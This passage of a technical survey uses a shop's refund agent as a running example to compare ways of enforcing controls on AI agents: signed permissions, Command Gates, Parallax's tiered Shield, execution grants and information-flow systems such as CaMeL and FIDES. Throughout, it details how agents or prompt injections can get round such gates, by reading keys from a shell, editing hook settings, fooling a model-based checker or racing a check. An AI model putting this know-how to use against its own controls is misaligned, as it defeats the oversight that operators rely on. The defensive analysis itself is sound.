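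A hook is code that a harness runs at a set moment, such as before each tool call. Even if a hook is on every path to the effect, it fails the tampering test if the agent can edit its settings. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent's trust score determines its privileges. According to mosiddi, an agent at the top level, with a score of at least 900 out of 1,000, has full system access and can modify policies. New agents start at the lowest level, and an organization can redefine the levels. But the toolkit fails the tampering test for top-level agents unless another control has to approve their policy changes.

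Hiding a tool from the model does not block access to it if the server still runs any call that names it. One developer in a Hugging Face forum thread, *How are you enforcing runtime policy and trust boundaries in agent systems*, described the deny lists in MCP development kits as "soft boundaries". That is a single anecdote, but Uppala's proxy guarded against the same weakness with its second check. The proxy was a gate because every call had to go through that check.

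Authorization is often strongest at the receiving service, because every route to an effect passes through it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a design in which the component that carries out actions rejects any request without a signed permission.

1. The gate converts the proposed action into a standard form, so that the same action always produces the same text.
2. It computes a hash of that text, a short fingerprint that changes if the action changes.
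3. If its policy allows the action, it signs a permission containing the fingerprint, the policy version and an expiry time.
4. The executing component checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the request it has received.

Permission for a $40 refund therefore cannot be used for a $5,000 one. In Fatmi's tests on a single machine, all 10,000 direct calls without permission failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permission for a different action.

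Fatmi calls the design non-bypassable but reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation. He defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permission, so a non-bypassable gate should score 1. Read literally, 0.9993 means 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test. The measure may have counted requests that lacked permission whether or not they ran, which would reconcile it with the zeros. However, the published definition includes only those that ran.

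The shop could not adopt this design unchanged, since a payments company is unlikely to check signatures from its customers' gates. The shop could instead put its own executing component in front of the payments service and give the key only to that component. Or, if the payments company lets customers cap a key at $100, the company's check becomes the gate. The cap would apply to refunds made through the shell as well as the refund tool, provided that the agent cannot get an uncapped key.

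### The dispute over Microsoft's toolkit

Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which developed a rival to Microsoft's toolkit. They compare their own system with Galileo Agent Control, Microsoft's toolkit and the Authorization Fabric, and write in their abstract that "in each, the agent invokes the control". They later write that Galileo's and Microsoft's products require the agent's framework to call them.

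Safety depends on the model's cooperation if the model chooses whether to request a check, but not if the framework requests one before every tool call. This difference matters little to Dobrin and Chmiel, who treat the agent's entire runtime as untrusted, because a compromised framework could skip the check too. It matters more to a team whose harness is ordinary code that the model cannot change.

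Microsoft concedes much of the criticism. Its limitations page describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", as opposed to isolation by the operating system or hardware, and leaves escape attempts to containers, network policies and access management. In the launch announcement, Microsoft (2026) told developers that governance was "a pip install and a few lines of configuration away". Anderson wrote that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit, and would probably have been sceptical of such an easy addition.

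Dobrin and Chmiel present the toolkit as a set of hooks inside agent frameworks, but it can also be deployed in other ways. In April 2026, before their paper appeared, mosiddi described running it as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's. Microsoft also describes placing it between an MCP client and its tool servers. A separate container keeps the toolkit's code and settings out of the agent's process, a separation that Dobrin and Chmiel list as a requirement for real control.

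An agent may still be able to bypass a sidecar. The example in mosiddi's post uses Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and puts the agent and the toolkit in the same pod, a group of containers that share a network address. Ordinary Kubernetes network policies apply to the whole pod, so a policy that lets the sidecar reach the payments service also lets the agent's container reach it. The agent then has to go through the sidecar to get a refund paid only if the sidecar alone can read the key.

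So Dobrin and Chmiel are right about the toolkit when it runs as a library inside an agent that can run its own code, but their claim doesn't hold for every deployment. Non-bypassability depends on the deployment, so the same software can have it in one company's system and lack it in another's. The same is true of their own kernel, which relies on the operator to close off other routes. Some details of Microsoft's toolkit may also have changed. The limitations page refers to version 4.0 as a future release, and Microsoft has since published version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's package for .NET, its software development platform.

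### Which effects, and which trusted components

A gate that can't be bypassed for one effect may not control others. The shop's gate controls individual refunds above $100. It does not stop free replacements, generous discount codes, or fifty refunds of $100 each, which cost as much as a single $5,000 refund. The agent might also get around the gate by emailing an employee to ask for a manual refund. The shop can route employees' refunds through the gate as well, or it can trust employees to judge such requests, which makes them part of the trusted computing base.

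Some failures that look like bypasses are gaps in the policy. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to read a customer database and post messages in Slack. The agent could publish the customer list using two calls that the toolkit allows. The gate checks both calls, so moving it would not help. The rules apply to each call separately, and preventing the leak requires a rule that takes the earlier call into account.

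The gate itself can create a path to other effects. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that the pattern of allowed and denied requests could leak information, and that their kernel does not yet include the known countermeasures.

Any guarantee also depends on the trusted computing base. For his reference monitor, Anderson assumed that the system identified its users correctly, the hardware worked, and other measures protected the building and communication lines. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the host machine and network are sound, and they do not claim to stop an operator who signs a malicious policy. Bhattarai and Vu leave the language model out of the trusted base, but using a fraud model to approve refunds would put a model back in it.

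Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole". A useful claim therefore names its effect and its assumptions. The shop could say that its agent cannot make the payments service issue a single refund above $100 without an employee's approval, provided that:

- the gate's code and the $100 rule are correct, and the agent cannot change either
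- the operating system keeps the shell away from the key
- the payments service rejects requests without a valid key
- the agent cannot obtain any other working key
- nobody with authority to issue or approve refunds does so merely because the agent asked

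## The gate at the tool call: propose, decide, execute

A common design puts the execution gate at the tool call and divides the work among three components. The model proposes an action, a separate program decides whether to allow it, and an adapter (the code that operates the real tool) carries it out. Only the adapter holds the credentials, so a proposal has no effect by itself.

### The Command Gate

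Bhattarai and Vu define this design formally and call it a Command Gate. The developer first writes down a "finite action calculus" with four parts:

- A, a finite set of action types
- T, a type system that fixes what kind of value each parameter can take
- P, a set of policy predicates, which are conditions that a proposed action either meets or fails
- σ, an authorization function that takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny"

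The context includes facts such as the user's identity and the scope of the session.

For example, the shop could define four action types: look up an order, issue a refund, ask an employee for approval, and reply to the customer. A refund would take an order number and an amount in whole cents. The predicates could require that the order exists, that total refunds on it never exceed what the customer paid, and that any refund above $100 has an employee's approval. The $40 refund for the broken mug would go through three phases.

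1. Propose: the model writes a refund action for order 4417 and 4,000 cents. A parser confirms that the action type is in A and that both parameters have the right types.
2. Decide: σ compares the proposal with the order record and the $100 limit, and returns "allow".
3. Execute: the adapter turns the action into a request to the payments service, attaches the key and sends it.

If the model proposes a $5,000 refund instead, σ returns "deny" and the adapter does nothing. If the model writes a bank transfer, the parser rejects it because A contains no such type. The shop's simpler check on amounts let through a $90 refund to someone who never bought anything, but the gate stops it because there is no order to match. A customer who lies about a broken mug still gets $40, since no predicate can check whether the mug is broken.

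The gate has to read the context from a source that the model cannot write to. If "approved by an employee" were a parameter of the refund action, a persuasive email could lead the model to fill it in. The gate should instead look for the approval in the shop's own records.

### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Theorem 4.1, Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee that no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of a denied action, also covers any action whose type is outside A. It assumes that the developer has implemented σ correctly, which they define as "deterministic, complete mediation, non-LLM". They give no proof, but a short one is enough:

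1. Suppose that an action takes effect.
2. By complete mediation, it went through the gate.
3. The gate executes an action only if its type is in A and σ returns "allow".
4. The action was therefore neither outside A nor denied.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the guarantee is the same for a well-trained model and for one that an attacker fully controls. However, the guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumptions. One of these, complete mediation, depends on the rest of the system rather than on σ. When the shop's shell could read the payments key, even a perfect σ would not have kept the money in the account. The theorem applies only once a gate is non-bypassable, which a developer has to establish by other means.

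The theorem also takes σ as written, even if it contains a mistake. The AWS sample policy made a harmless mistake when it denied a refund of exactly $500. But if a developer typed a limit of $1,000 where the shop meant $100, the gate would allow a $900 refund, and the theorem would still hold because σ did not deny it.

The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes in the adapter. Suppose σ approves 4,000 cents and the adapter sends the number 4,000 to a service that expects dollars. Bhattarai and Vu guard against such errors by placing the adapters in the trusted computing base, along with the parser, the policy engine, the audit log and the component that tracks data labels. They want all of these to work without a language model.

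They consider the objection that a finite set of actions is too restrictive, and reply that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow and that it is better to do so explicitly. A developer can add any legitimate action to the set, but not "unbounded, free-form execution". This is a good answer for the shop, whose agent needs four actions, but a weaker one for a coding agent, whose job includes running commands that nobody listed in advance. A developer could add a "run command" action that takes any text, but then checking that an action is in A would rule out very little, and σ would have to judge the text.

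### Privilege separation and Parallax

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a gate for an agent that runs commands. Its open-source implementation, OpenParallax, is a personal assistant that works on the user's computer.

The design relies on privilege separation, which divides a program into parts with different powers so that an attacker who takes over one part does not gain the powers of another. Fokou traces it to work that Provos, Friedl and Honeyman published in 2003 on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. They split OpenSSH into an unprivileged process that handles network traffic, where attacks are most likely to arrive, and a privileged monitor that controls authentication. The two communicate only through a defined channel. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can send requests to the monitor but cannot use the monitor's powers.

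In Parallax, the agent process is exposed to attack because its model reads text from strangers. The process runs the conversation with the model and has no access to files or a shell. It connects only to the model's provider and the engine process. The engine holds the tools, checks each proposed action and executes those that pass. If the agent hands part of a task to another agent, the second agent gets its own restricted process and its proposals go through the same checks.

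The comparison with OpenSSH fits the separation better than the decision. OpenSSH's monitor can decide whether to allow a login by checking the password, but Parallax's engine may have to decide whether the user wanted a file deleted, which has no equivalent test.

A configuration mistake could give the agent process access it should not have. So at every launch, the process tries several actions that should fail, including writing a file, reading a known file and connecting to an unauthorized address. If any of them succeeds, the system does not start.

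### Four tiers of decision

The part of the engine that checks actions is named Shield. It begins with protections that Fokou wrote into the compiled program, where no setting can change them. These block all access to Shield's configuration file and audit log, for example. Shield then applies up to four tiers of checks:

- Tier 0 applies fixed rules to the type of action and its target. A rule can deny the action, allow it or send it to a particular higher tier. Actions that match no rule go to Tier 1.
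- Tier 1 compares the action with 37 patterns of known dangerous content and, at the same time, runs a small classifier trained on about 16,000 labelled texts to recognise prompt injection. If a pattern matches, or the classifier reports an injection with at least 85% confidence, Shield blocks the action. If the classifier is less confident, the action goes to Tier 2.
- Tier 2 asks a second language model, which receives the action and its content but none of the conversation. By default, Shield makes at most 100 such calls a day.
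- Tier 3 asks the user and denies the action if nobody answers within five minutes.

An error at any tier also blocks the action. Shield can use labels that record how sensitive data is, so it can block sending a confidential file to an outside address.

Fokou withheld the conversation from the Tier 2 model so that an attacker could not use it to influence the decision. The action may still contain an attacker's text, so Shield includes a secret string in its request and blocks the action if the model's reply does not repeat the string exactly. This catches replies in which the attacker's text has led the model to omit or change the string, but not a reply that repeats the string and wrongly calls the action safe.

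Tier 2 also doesn't meet Bhattarai and Vu's conditions, because it puts a language model inside the gate. If the separation between the processes holds, their theorem applies to actions that Tier 0 denies, because a fixed rule decides those. An attacker may be able to get the classifier and the second model to approve an action, a weakness they share with the shop's fraud model.

Fokou's last protection covers harmful actions that Shield lets through. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, it saves a copy so that the user can restore the earlier state. By default it keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, so an agent that made several hundred changes could push out the copies the user needs. Restoring a file cannot undo a sent email or a payment. Fokou recommends that fixed rules require human approval for irreversible actions outside the computer.

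### Testing Parallax

Fokou tested Shield with 280 harmful tool calls in nine categories, including direct and hidden instructions, disguised commands, harmful sequences of individually harmless steps, and attacks on Shield itself. He sent the calls straight to Shield instead of trying to make a model write them, so the test assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. He also sent 50 legitimate actions, such as installing software, editing files and sending email.

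He used two settings. The stricter runs the Tier 1 classifier on every type of action that reaches it. The default skips the classifier for seven types, including writing files, sending email and making web requests, and passes these to the Tier 2 model.

| | Default setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls blocked | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 280 of 280 (100%) |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0 of 50 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

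The strictest setting would be hard to use because it blocked more than a third of ordinary work. Fokou compares it to overly aggressive antivirus software, which people switched off. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 mistaken blocks. It had learned to recognise prompt injection in text, not to tell safe actions from harmful ones, and it flagged ordinary files and emails with complete confidence.

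The Tier 2 model caused the other four mistaken blocks, all on commands that follow the same route under both settings. Fokou attributes them to variation in the model's answers between runs. If so, the default setting could have blocked the same four actions on another run, raising its rate from 0% to 8%. Even without that variation, 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

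All three harmful calls that got through the default setting were decision errors. Each reached Shield, but the Tier 2 model judged it harmless. The calls were a file deletion, a web request to a plausible address and a command that the model thought would only read information. The model lacked context that might have revealed the harm, because Fokou had withheld it to protect the model from manipulation.

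However, the test could not have shown whether the agent could bypass Shield. Fokou sent the calls directly to Shield, so the results would have been the same if the agent process had had full access to the disk. He concludes that the architectural boundary holds even when an attacker controls the model, but the 280 cases support a narrower claim, that Shield usually decides correctly about calls like these. The evidence for the separation is the design and the checks at launch.

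Fokou wrote the system, the harmful calls and the rules. Testing exposed gaps in his first set of rules, which he closed with new rules and 17 new patterns before the run that produced the published figures. Fixing such gaps is a good use of a test, but the final score then partly measures how well the rules fit these particular cases. Attacks written by someone else would give a better estimate of how Shield handles new ones.

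Refusal did well on the same kinds of attack. In preliminary runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, none of the models proposed a harmful call in any category, with or without Shield. Fokou has therefore not shown Shield preventing harm that any of these three models would have caused. Shield isn't redundant, though, because attackers can adapt and weaker models behave differently. The smaller Qwen 2.5 3B readily proposed deleting files in a brief manual test.

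It is unclear how much Shield depends on its second language model. Fokou says the system stays safe on Tiers 0 and 1 alone, but he attributes 73 of 280 blocks to Tier 2. Those figures presumably come from the strictest setting, since the default blocked only 277 calls, and the default sends even more decisions to Tier 2. A busy agent could use up the 100 daily Tier 2 calls. Fokou writes that Shield then falls back on the lower tiers, but he does not explain what happens to a file edit that would normally skip the classifier and go to Tier 2. If Shield blocks the edit, the agent may be unable to edit files until the next day. If Shield allows it, only the fixed rules and patterns protect the user.

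The test of the human tier was much smaller and used simulated answers. Only four of the 12 cases meant for that tier reached it. Fokou reports that the lower tiers "caught" the other eight and calls this correct behaviour. But only five of the 12 cases were attacks, so at least three of those eight were legitimate. If the lower tiers blocked these legitimate cases, the blocks were false alarms that are missing from the count of 50.

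Shield's Tier 0 checks take less than a millisecond, but the median was about 1.9 seconds for Tier 1 and 2.1 seconds for Tier 2. Fokou attributes the Tier 1 delay to the way the program loads its classifier, and expects to reduce it to less than 50 milliseconds. Bhattarai and Vu set a target of less than 50 milliseconds for a Command Gate's median decision, but report no measurements. Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds on a single machine for a gate that decides by fixed policy. Structural enforcement can therefore be fast when the decision is simple, and most of Parallax's delay comes from its learned checks.

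Shield checks the command that starts a script, but not what the script then does. Blocking the script's actions requires enforcement below the tool call.

### The gap between check and use

Both designs described so far check one action at a time, which leaves the shop exposed to a series of small refunds. Suppose the shop adds a refund limit of $100 per customer per day. A customer then sends two emails at once about different orders, and two copies of the agent each propose a $60 refund.

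| Step | First refund | Second refund | Total paid today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads a total of $0 and allows $60 | | $0 |
| 2 | | The gate reads a total of $0 and allows $60 | $0 |
| 3 | The adapter pays | | $60 |
| 4 | | The adapter pays | $120 |

The customer receives $120, although both refunds went through the gate and σ applied the rule correctly each time. Theorem 4.1 still holds, because σ denied neither refund. The theorem's guarantee covers the context that σ receives, and that context was outdated by the time the second payment went out.

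Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it is much older than AI agents. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) acknowledges that none of the patterns it uses against the flaw is new.

Agents can lengthen the gap because a language model takes time to choose an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. After such an agent captures the state of a page, the model may take several seconds or longer to decide what to do. If the page changes in the meantime, the browser applies the action to the changed page. A second check immediately before the action shortens the gap, but the page can still change between that check and the action. Human approval can make the gap even longer. Parallax, for example, waits up to five minutes for an answer.

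Partial remedies have had modest results so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 66-task benchmark on which researchers combined prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes and merging separate tools. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

The shop can do better because it controls the record of refunds. It needs to make the check and the update atomic, which means that no other request can read or change the total between them:

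```
as one atomic step:
    if paid_today + amount <= 100:
        paid_today = paid_today + amount
        allow
    otherwise:
        deny
```

The first refund now raises the total to $60 before the gate checks the second. The second would bring the total to $120, so the gate denies it. The gate reserves the money before the adapter pays, so the shop must also release the reservation if the payment fails.

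Fokou lists rapid sequential requests among the possible attacks on Shield. The defences he describes for that category protect Shield from tampering and limit calls to the second model, but they don't make a check and its effect atomic.

### Execution grants

The shop cannot always put the whole decision into one atomic step, because an employee may take an hour to approve a refund and the gate cannot hold up every other refund in the meantime. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026) specifies a way to make a decision early and check that it still applies when the action runs.

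1. The gate decides on a single action in which every parameter already has a value.
2. It records the decision with fingerprints of the action, the evidence and the context, along with the policy versions and a period of validity.
3. If the decision was "allow", a separate step issues an execution grant, which permits that one action once.
4. When the agent's system presents the grant, the component that controls the effect checks that the action, policies, evidence and context still match. It also checks that the grant has not expired and that nobody has used or revoked it.
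5. If every check succeeds, the component marks the grant as used and produces the effect. These checks, the marking and the effect must together form one atomic step.

Fatmi's signed permissions similarly tie an approval to an exact action. Wu and colleagues add explicit rules for requests that arrive together. For example, if someone revokes a grant while an agent is using it, whichever change comes first is final.

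The context check stops the second of the two $60 refunds. The rule that a grant works only once would not stop it, because each refund has its own grant. Suppose both grants record that the customer has received $0 today. Using the first grant raises the total to $60, so the second grant no longer matches the current total and the component rejects it. The shop's gate must then decide again, and this time the refund would exceed the cap. This works only if the shop includes the daily total in the recorded context and updates it in the same atomic step as the payment.

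Exact matching can also reject harmless actions. If the two refunds were $30 each, the first would still invalidate the second grant, even though the $60 total is within the cap. The second refund would go through after a new decision, but an agent that handles many related actions could spend much of its time requesting new decisions. For a simple spending cap, the atomic update above is more practical. Grants are more useful when an approval depends on several facts that may change before the action runs.

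*ZeroGate* (2026) uses similar single-use passes to save time. If a team finishes a report before its release time, an approval service can review the exact file, destination and account in advance, so the application has less to do at release. If the file or destination changes, a new approval is required. Early approval makes the final checks more important because a budget has more time to run out and a decision has more time to expire.

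Wu and colleagues, at a security company in Chengdu, tested a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant raced a request to revoke it, and nothing took effect after the revocation. These tests support the single-use rule but don't cover two grants that compete for the same budget, which is the problem the shop faces.

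Like Theorem 4.1, their formal results depend on stated assumptions, but they require more of them, including complete mediation, an adapter that carries out exactly the approved action, and an atomic final step. They describe several of the results as direct consequences of the rules and do not claim that any particular deployment is non-bypassable.

The atomic final step is the hardest of these assumptions for the shop to meet. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the grant and the simulated effect were in the same program, so one lock could cover both. The shop keeps its grants in its own database, but another company moves the money. If the shop marks a grant as used and then crashes before it sends the request, the customer gets nothing. If it sends the request first and crashes before marking the grant as used, a retry may pay the customer twice.

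Many payments services help with this by accepting a unique identifier with each request and paying only once per identifier. The shop can then mark the grant as used, send the request, and safely resend it after a crash. Fatmi's gate recognises repeats by the action's fingerprint, and it produced no double executions when 64 workers submitted a million copies of one request. But a fingerprint of only the order and amount may not be enough for the shop. If a customer broke two identical mugs from the same order, the second $40 refund would look like a repeat of the first, so each refund needs its own identifier.

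## Gates that track where data came from

A gate that checks each tool call separately can approve a refund that goes to a thief. Suppose the shop wants to help customers whose cards have expired, so its refund tool now takes a bank account as well as an order number and an amount. An employee asks the agent to refund the broken mug on order 4417. An attacker posing as the customer has emailed a different account number, and the model copies it into the tool call. The order exists and the amount is $40, so the gate allows the refund.

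If the shop permitted refunds only to the account in its records, an employee could not enter a new account for a customer who has phoned. Whether a new account number is acceptable depends on whether the employee typed it or it came from a stranger's email, so the gate cannot decide by checking the number alone. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to permit it. The email may supply facts about the mug, but only the employee can authorize a new account. To apply that distinction, the gate needs a record, kept outside the model, of where the number came from.

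### Labels, propagation and checks

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, updates the labels as software computes with the data, and checks them before the data leaves the system or triggers an effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents and uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether an untrusted person could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

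When software combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. For integrity, one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. The shop's rule could then be:

```
label(result) = untrusted if any input is untrusted, otherwise trusted

allow a refund only if
    the decision to call the tool is trusted, and
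    the account number is trusted
```

Language models make the middle step difficult. When an ordinary program copies an account number, we can trace the copy to its source, but nobody can reliably trace which words in a prompt led a model to write a particular word. Costa and colleagues therefore give a model's output the combined label of everything the model read. Once the shop's agent has read one email from a stranger, all its later output in that conversation counts as untrusted, and the rule above blocks every refund.

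Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. Bhattarai and Vu's architecture includes information-flow control. Their sample labels form one chain, from untrusted through internal to confidential, and data can move up it. This chain can keep confidential records out of public emails, much as Parallax's sensitivity labels do, but it would also let the stranger's account number move up into the refund tool.

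### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids tainting the planner by never showing it untrusted data. It builds on the "dual-LLM pattern" that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and works as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the trusted request and writes a program for the whole task.
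2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This second model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tracks the source of every value and applies the policy before each tool call.

For the broken mug, the privileged model might write this program:

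```
order = look_up_order(4417)
email = latest_email(order.customer)
item  = quarantined_model("Which item arrived broken?", email)
refund(order   = 4417,
       amount  = order.price[item],
       account = order.account)
```

The hostile email cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before the interpreter opened the email. It cannot change the account either, because that value comes from the order record. But it can name the wrong item. If the order also included a $90 teapot, the quarantined model might return "teapot". The interpreter has recorded that the amount depends on the email, so the shop has to decide whether its policy allows that. A reasonable policy could let an email influence the amount, up to $100, but never the account.

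*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two protections. Control-flow integrity means that the plan alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Keeping the planner away from untrusted data ensures this. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the calls' arguments or the values that conditions depend on, and it also requires labels and a policy.

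The first protection also requires trustworthy tool descriptions, because the planner reads them. Costa and colleagues assume the descriptions are trustworthy, but the shop could not assume this about an MCP server run by a stranger.

If the employee instead asks for a refund "to the account in the customer's email", the program has to get the account number from the quarantined model, so the number is labeled untrusted and the policy blocks the call. An honest customer with a new account has to wait until an employee confirms the number, because honest and hostile emails get the same labels.

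### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack applications, and plants attacks in the data the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of these attacks with "comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026) reports worse task performance when the released CaMeL code was run on the benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which keeps the usual loop of calling a tool and reading the result, completed 59 and let a small share of attacks through.

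Some of the loss comes from the policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that it completed half as many with the checks on.

Missing documentation can account for more of the shortfall. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's output before the tool runs, so it needs to know the output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add return formats to every tool description to get reasonable results, and notes that the original evaluation did the same. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job, which may be true for the shop's few tools, but it would take more work across public MCP servers. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular servers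 declared an output format. The *SecureClaw* run also needed adapters to connect CaMeL to its test setup, so 29 out of 97 may understate what a carefully documented deployment could do.

### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, calls the planner again after each step, so the plan can change as results arrive. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

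A FIDES policy can also depend on how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little for an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planner read it even if it came from untrusted text. The shop's planner could ask whether the email reports a broken item, read "yes", and refund the account on file. An attacker could trigger an undeserved refund this way but not send it to another account. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody can tell a harmless release from a leak on a given run. Costa and colleagues left the feature out of their main evaluation.

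That evaluation used GPT-4o and compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads every tool result directly. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four suites.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Basic planner, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
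| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

Policy checks halved the basic planner's average score, and FIDES recovered about a fifth of the loss. No attacks succeeded with the checks in place, compared with 152 against the unchecked basic planner. Without policy checks, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES, so hiding data from the planner did not stop every attack on its own.

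FIDES with checks had zero successful attacks only after Costa and colleagues inspected and reclassified three that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes. One of their grounds for reclassifying an attack was that the policy had allowed the action. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, which is slightly weaker than saying that no attacker gained anything.

### Which tasks are lost

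Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the plan depends on the data. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, 51 with a fixed sequence in which a model must also interpret some text, and 20 whose steps depend on what the data contains. This last group includes 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks, but only 4 of the other 60.

In many of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. The labels do not record that the user wanted the agent to follow the file, so FIDES cannot distinguish this case from a prompt injection, in which outside text also determines where money goes.

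Other failures came from the model's mistakes. GPT-4o confused variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels that it didn't need, which made the conversation untrusted. Better planners make fewer such mistakes. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, and its average lead over the basic planner with the same checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better still, though no planner can complete a task that the policy forbids.

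*SPA* (2026), which applies plan-first flow control to agents that persist across several requests, shows that stopping the last few attacks can greatly reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. On single AgentDojo requests, its best configuration completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks without flow control and 29.0% with it. About 53% of the runs with flow control ended at a flow check, usually because the plan would have passed one tool's untrusted output to a more trusted tool. Planning first had already stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks, and flow control stopped those 4 as well. The trade-off might be more worthwhile against an attacker who adapts to the defence, or for a company that could not survive even one successful attack.

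### Recovering after a block

If labels can only become stricter, an agent that reads one untrusted email stays restricted for the rest of its run. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for their own system. When a call fails because the conversation is no longer trusted enough, no amount of further reading can unblock it. Their remedy is to return possible next steps with the denial:

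- If the policy requires an earlier action, such as a review, the agent can complete that first.
- An outside authority can approve the exact call once, without changing any labels.
- An approved program can transform the data, for example by removing secrets, or establish a missing label.
- The agent can read the untrusted material in a temporary copy of the conversation, which returns only a value from a fixed list. The main conversation keeps its earlier label.

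The shop's agent could use a temporary copy to read the email and return "broken", "late" or "other". An attacker might still trick the copy into returning the wrong value. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and let the system's owner decide whether to trust the answer. The outside authority may be a rule, a person or another language model. If it is a language model, the exception again depends on a learned judgement.

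Before a call runs, APPA also works out what label it would produce. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single step. A check on the conversation's current label would allow the call because nothing in the conversation is secret yet. APPA adds the ledger's label in advance, so it blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

In tests on simulated company workflows and a security benchmark, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These tasks did not come from AgentDojo, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for FIDES or CaMeL.

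Garby and colleagues provide more comparable evidence. They designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label and the program itself controls when to isolate a conversation. With enforcement always on, their agent completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. On that suite, at least, a system could enforce flow rules without losing half its completed tasks, as CaMeL did when its checks were on.

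### Agents that use a screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Such agents normally look at the screen before every click, but here the planner writes a program in advance, with branches for what might appear. A quarantined model describes the screen, a second call checks that description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average program had 41 tool calls and almost as many branches, compared with about 5 tool calls on AgentDojo.

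They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and report that it kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation. With isolation, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 62 of them (57%), but the first attempt succeeded on only 31 (28%). A user would get the 57% only with a reliable way to recognize which attempt succeeded.

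The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a smaller model, UI-TARS, but the model had up to three attempts with isolation and apparently only one without it. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, one attempt with isolation succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with about 17.7% for the undefended model.

Isolation used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used almost 30 times as many tokens, because it sends the full history to the planner at every step.

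Foerster and colleagues left out data-flow policies because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. An attacker could not add new actions, but misleading content on the screen could steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan. The researchers tried two defences that cross-checked the quarantined model's output, and attacks got past both.

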